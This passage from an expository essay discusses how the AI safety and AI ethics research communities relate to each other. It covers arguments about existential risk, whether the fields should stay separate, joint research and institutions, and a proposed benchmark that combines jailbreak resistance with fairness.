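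That is too pessimistic as a description of the whole safety field. Bengio's argument rests on precaution and doesn't depend on a trillion lives being at stake. Because the stakes are still so high, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". This puts the burden of proof on the sceptics, whereas Müller and Spielkamp put it on those who predict disaster. People can argue about where the burden belongs without first agreeing on a theory of value.

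Many safety researchers don't need to settle the question of existential risk. An engineer can work on stopping a reward model from favouring long answers, or from favouring men, without a view on extinction. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed research, found a great deal of safety work on immediate problems in current systems, and warns that tying the field to existential risk may drive away people who would otherwise contribute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise criticises a tendency to reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems.

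### The case for staying apart

Some researchers see reasons to keep the two communities separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more bridges between them but accept that a merger might be undesirable, since two groups working independently can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would dilute. Jha and colleagues go further. They think the aims of the two fields sometimes conflict, so they call Roytburg and Miller's plans for unification "premature" and recommend that major conferences give different kinds of alignment research separate tracks and reviewers.

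Working independently helps two groups more when they test the same claim in different ways than when they work out the same method twice. Specialist reviewers would probably catch more errors within their own area, but they would be less likely to notice that a reward model penalty proposed as new is an existing fairness criterion. A paper that applies safety theorems to unfair predictions, as Ashurst and colleagues' does, needs reviewers who know both literatures. Conferences could keep separate reviewer pools and still send such papers to one reviewer from each.

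### Joint work and joint institutions

Ashurst and colleagues show that joint work is possible, as do *Agent Incentives* and Karvonen and Marks's study of hiring. Each project needed a shared technical problem and somebody who knew the tools, but the researchers didn't have to agree on which risk matters most. The incentive papers relied on the same few people, so the exchange could easily have stopped if Carey and Everitt had moved on to other subjects.

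The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI tries to make contact between the two communities less dependent on individuals. Roytburg and Miller, who addressed their paper to the association's community, welcome it as a first step towards unification, but note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want it to run joint tracks, workshops and doctoral training that require technical and social scientists to write together. In 2026, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also named the association as a recent effort to build a mixed community, but they still listed joint PhD programmes, shared peer review standards and teams that test models across both fields as ideas to explore.

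Carlini, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, asks the two communities to stop fighting and work together to persuade everyone else, arguing that doom is "just another point on the same spectrum" as more familiar harms. That may help with campaigning, but researchers also need a specific problem to work on. Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that requires a model to resist jailbreaks and satisfy a group fairness criterion at the same time. Most of the method for training such a model already exists, since a Seldonian algorithm can take both requirements as constraints.
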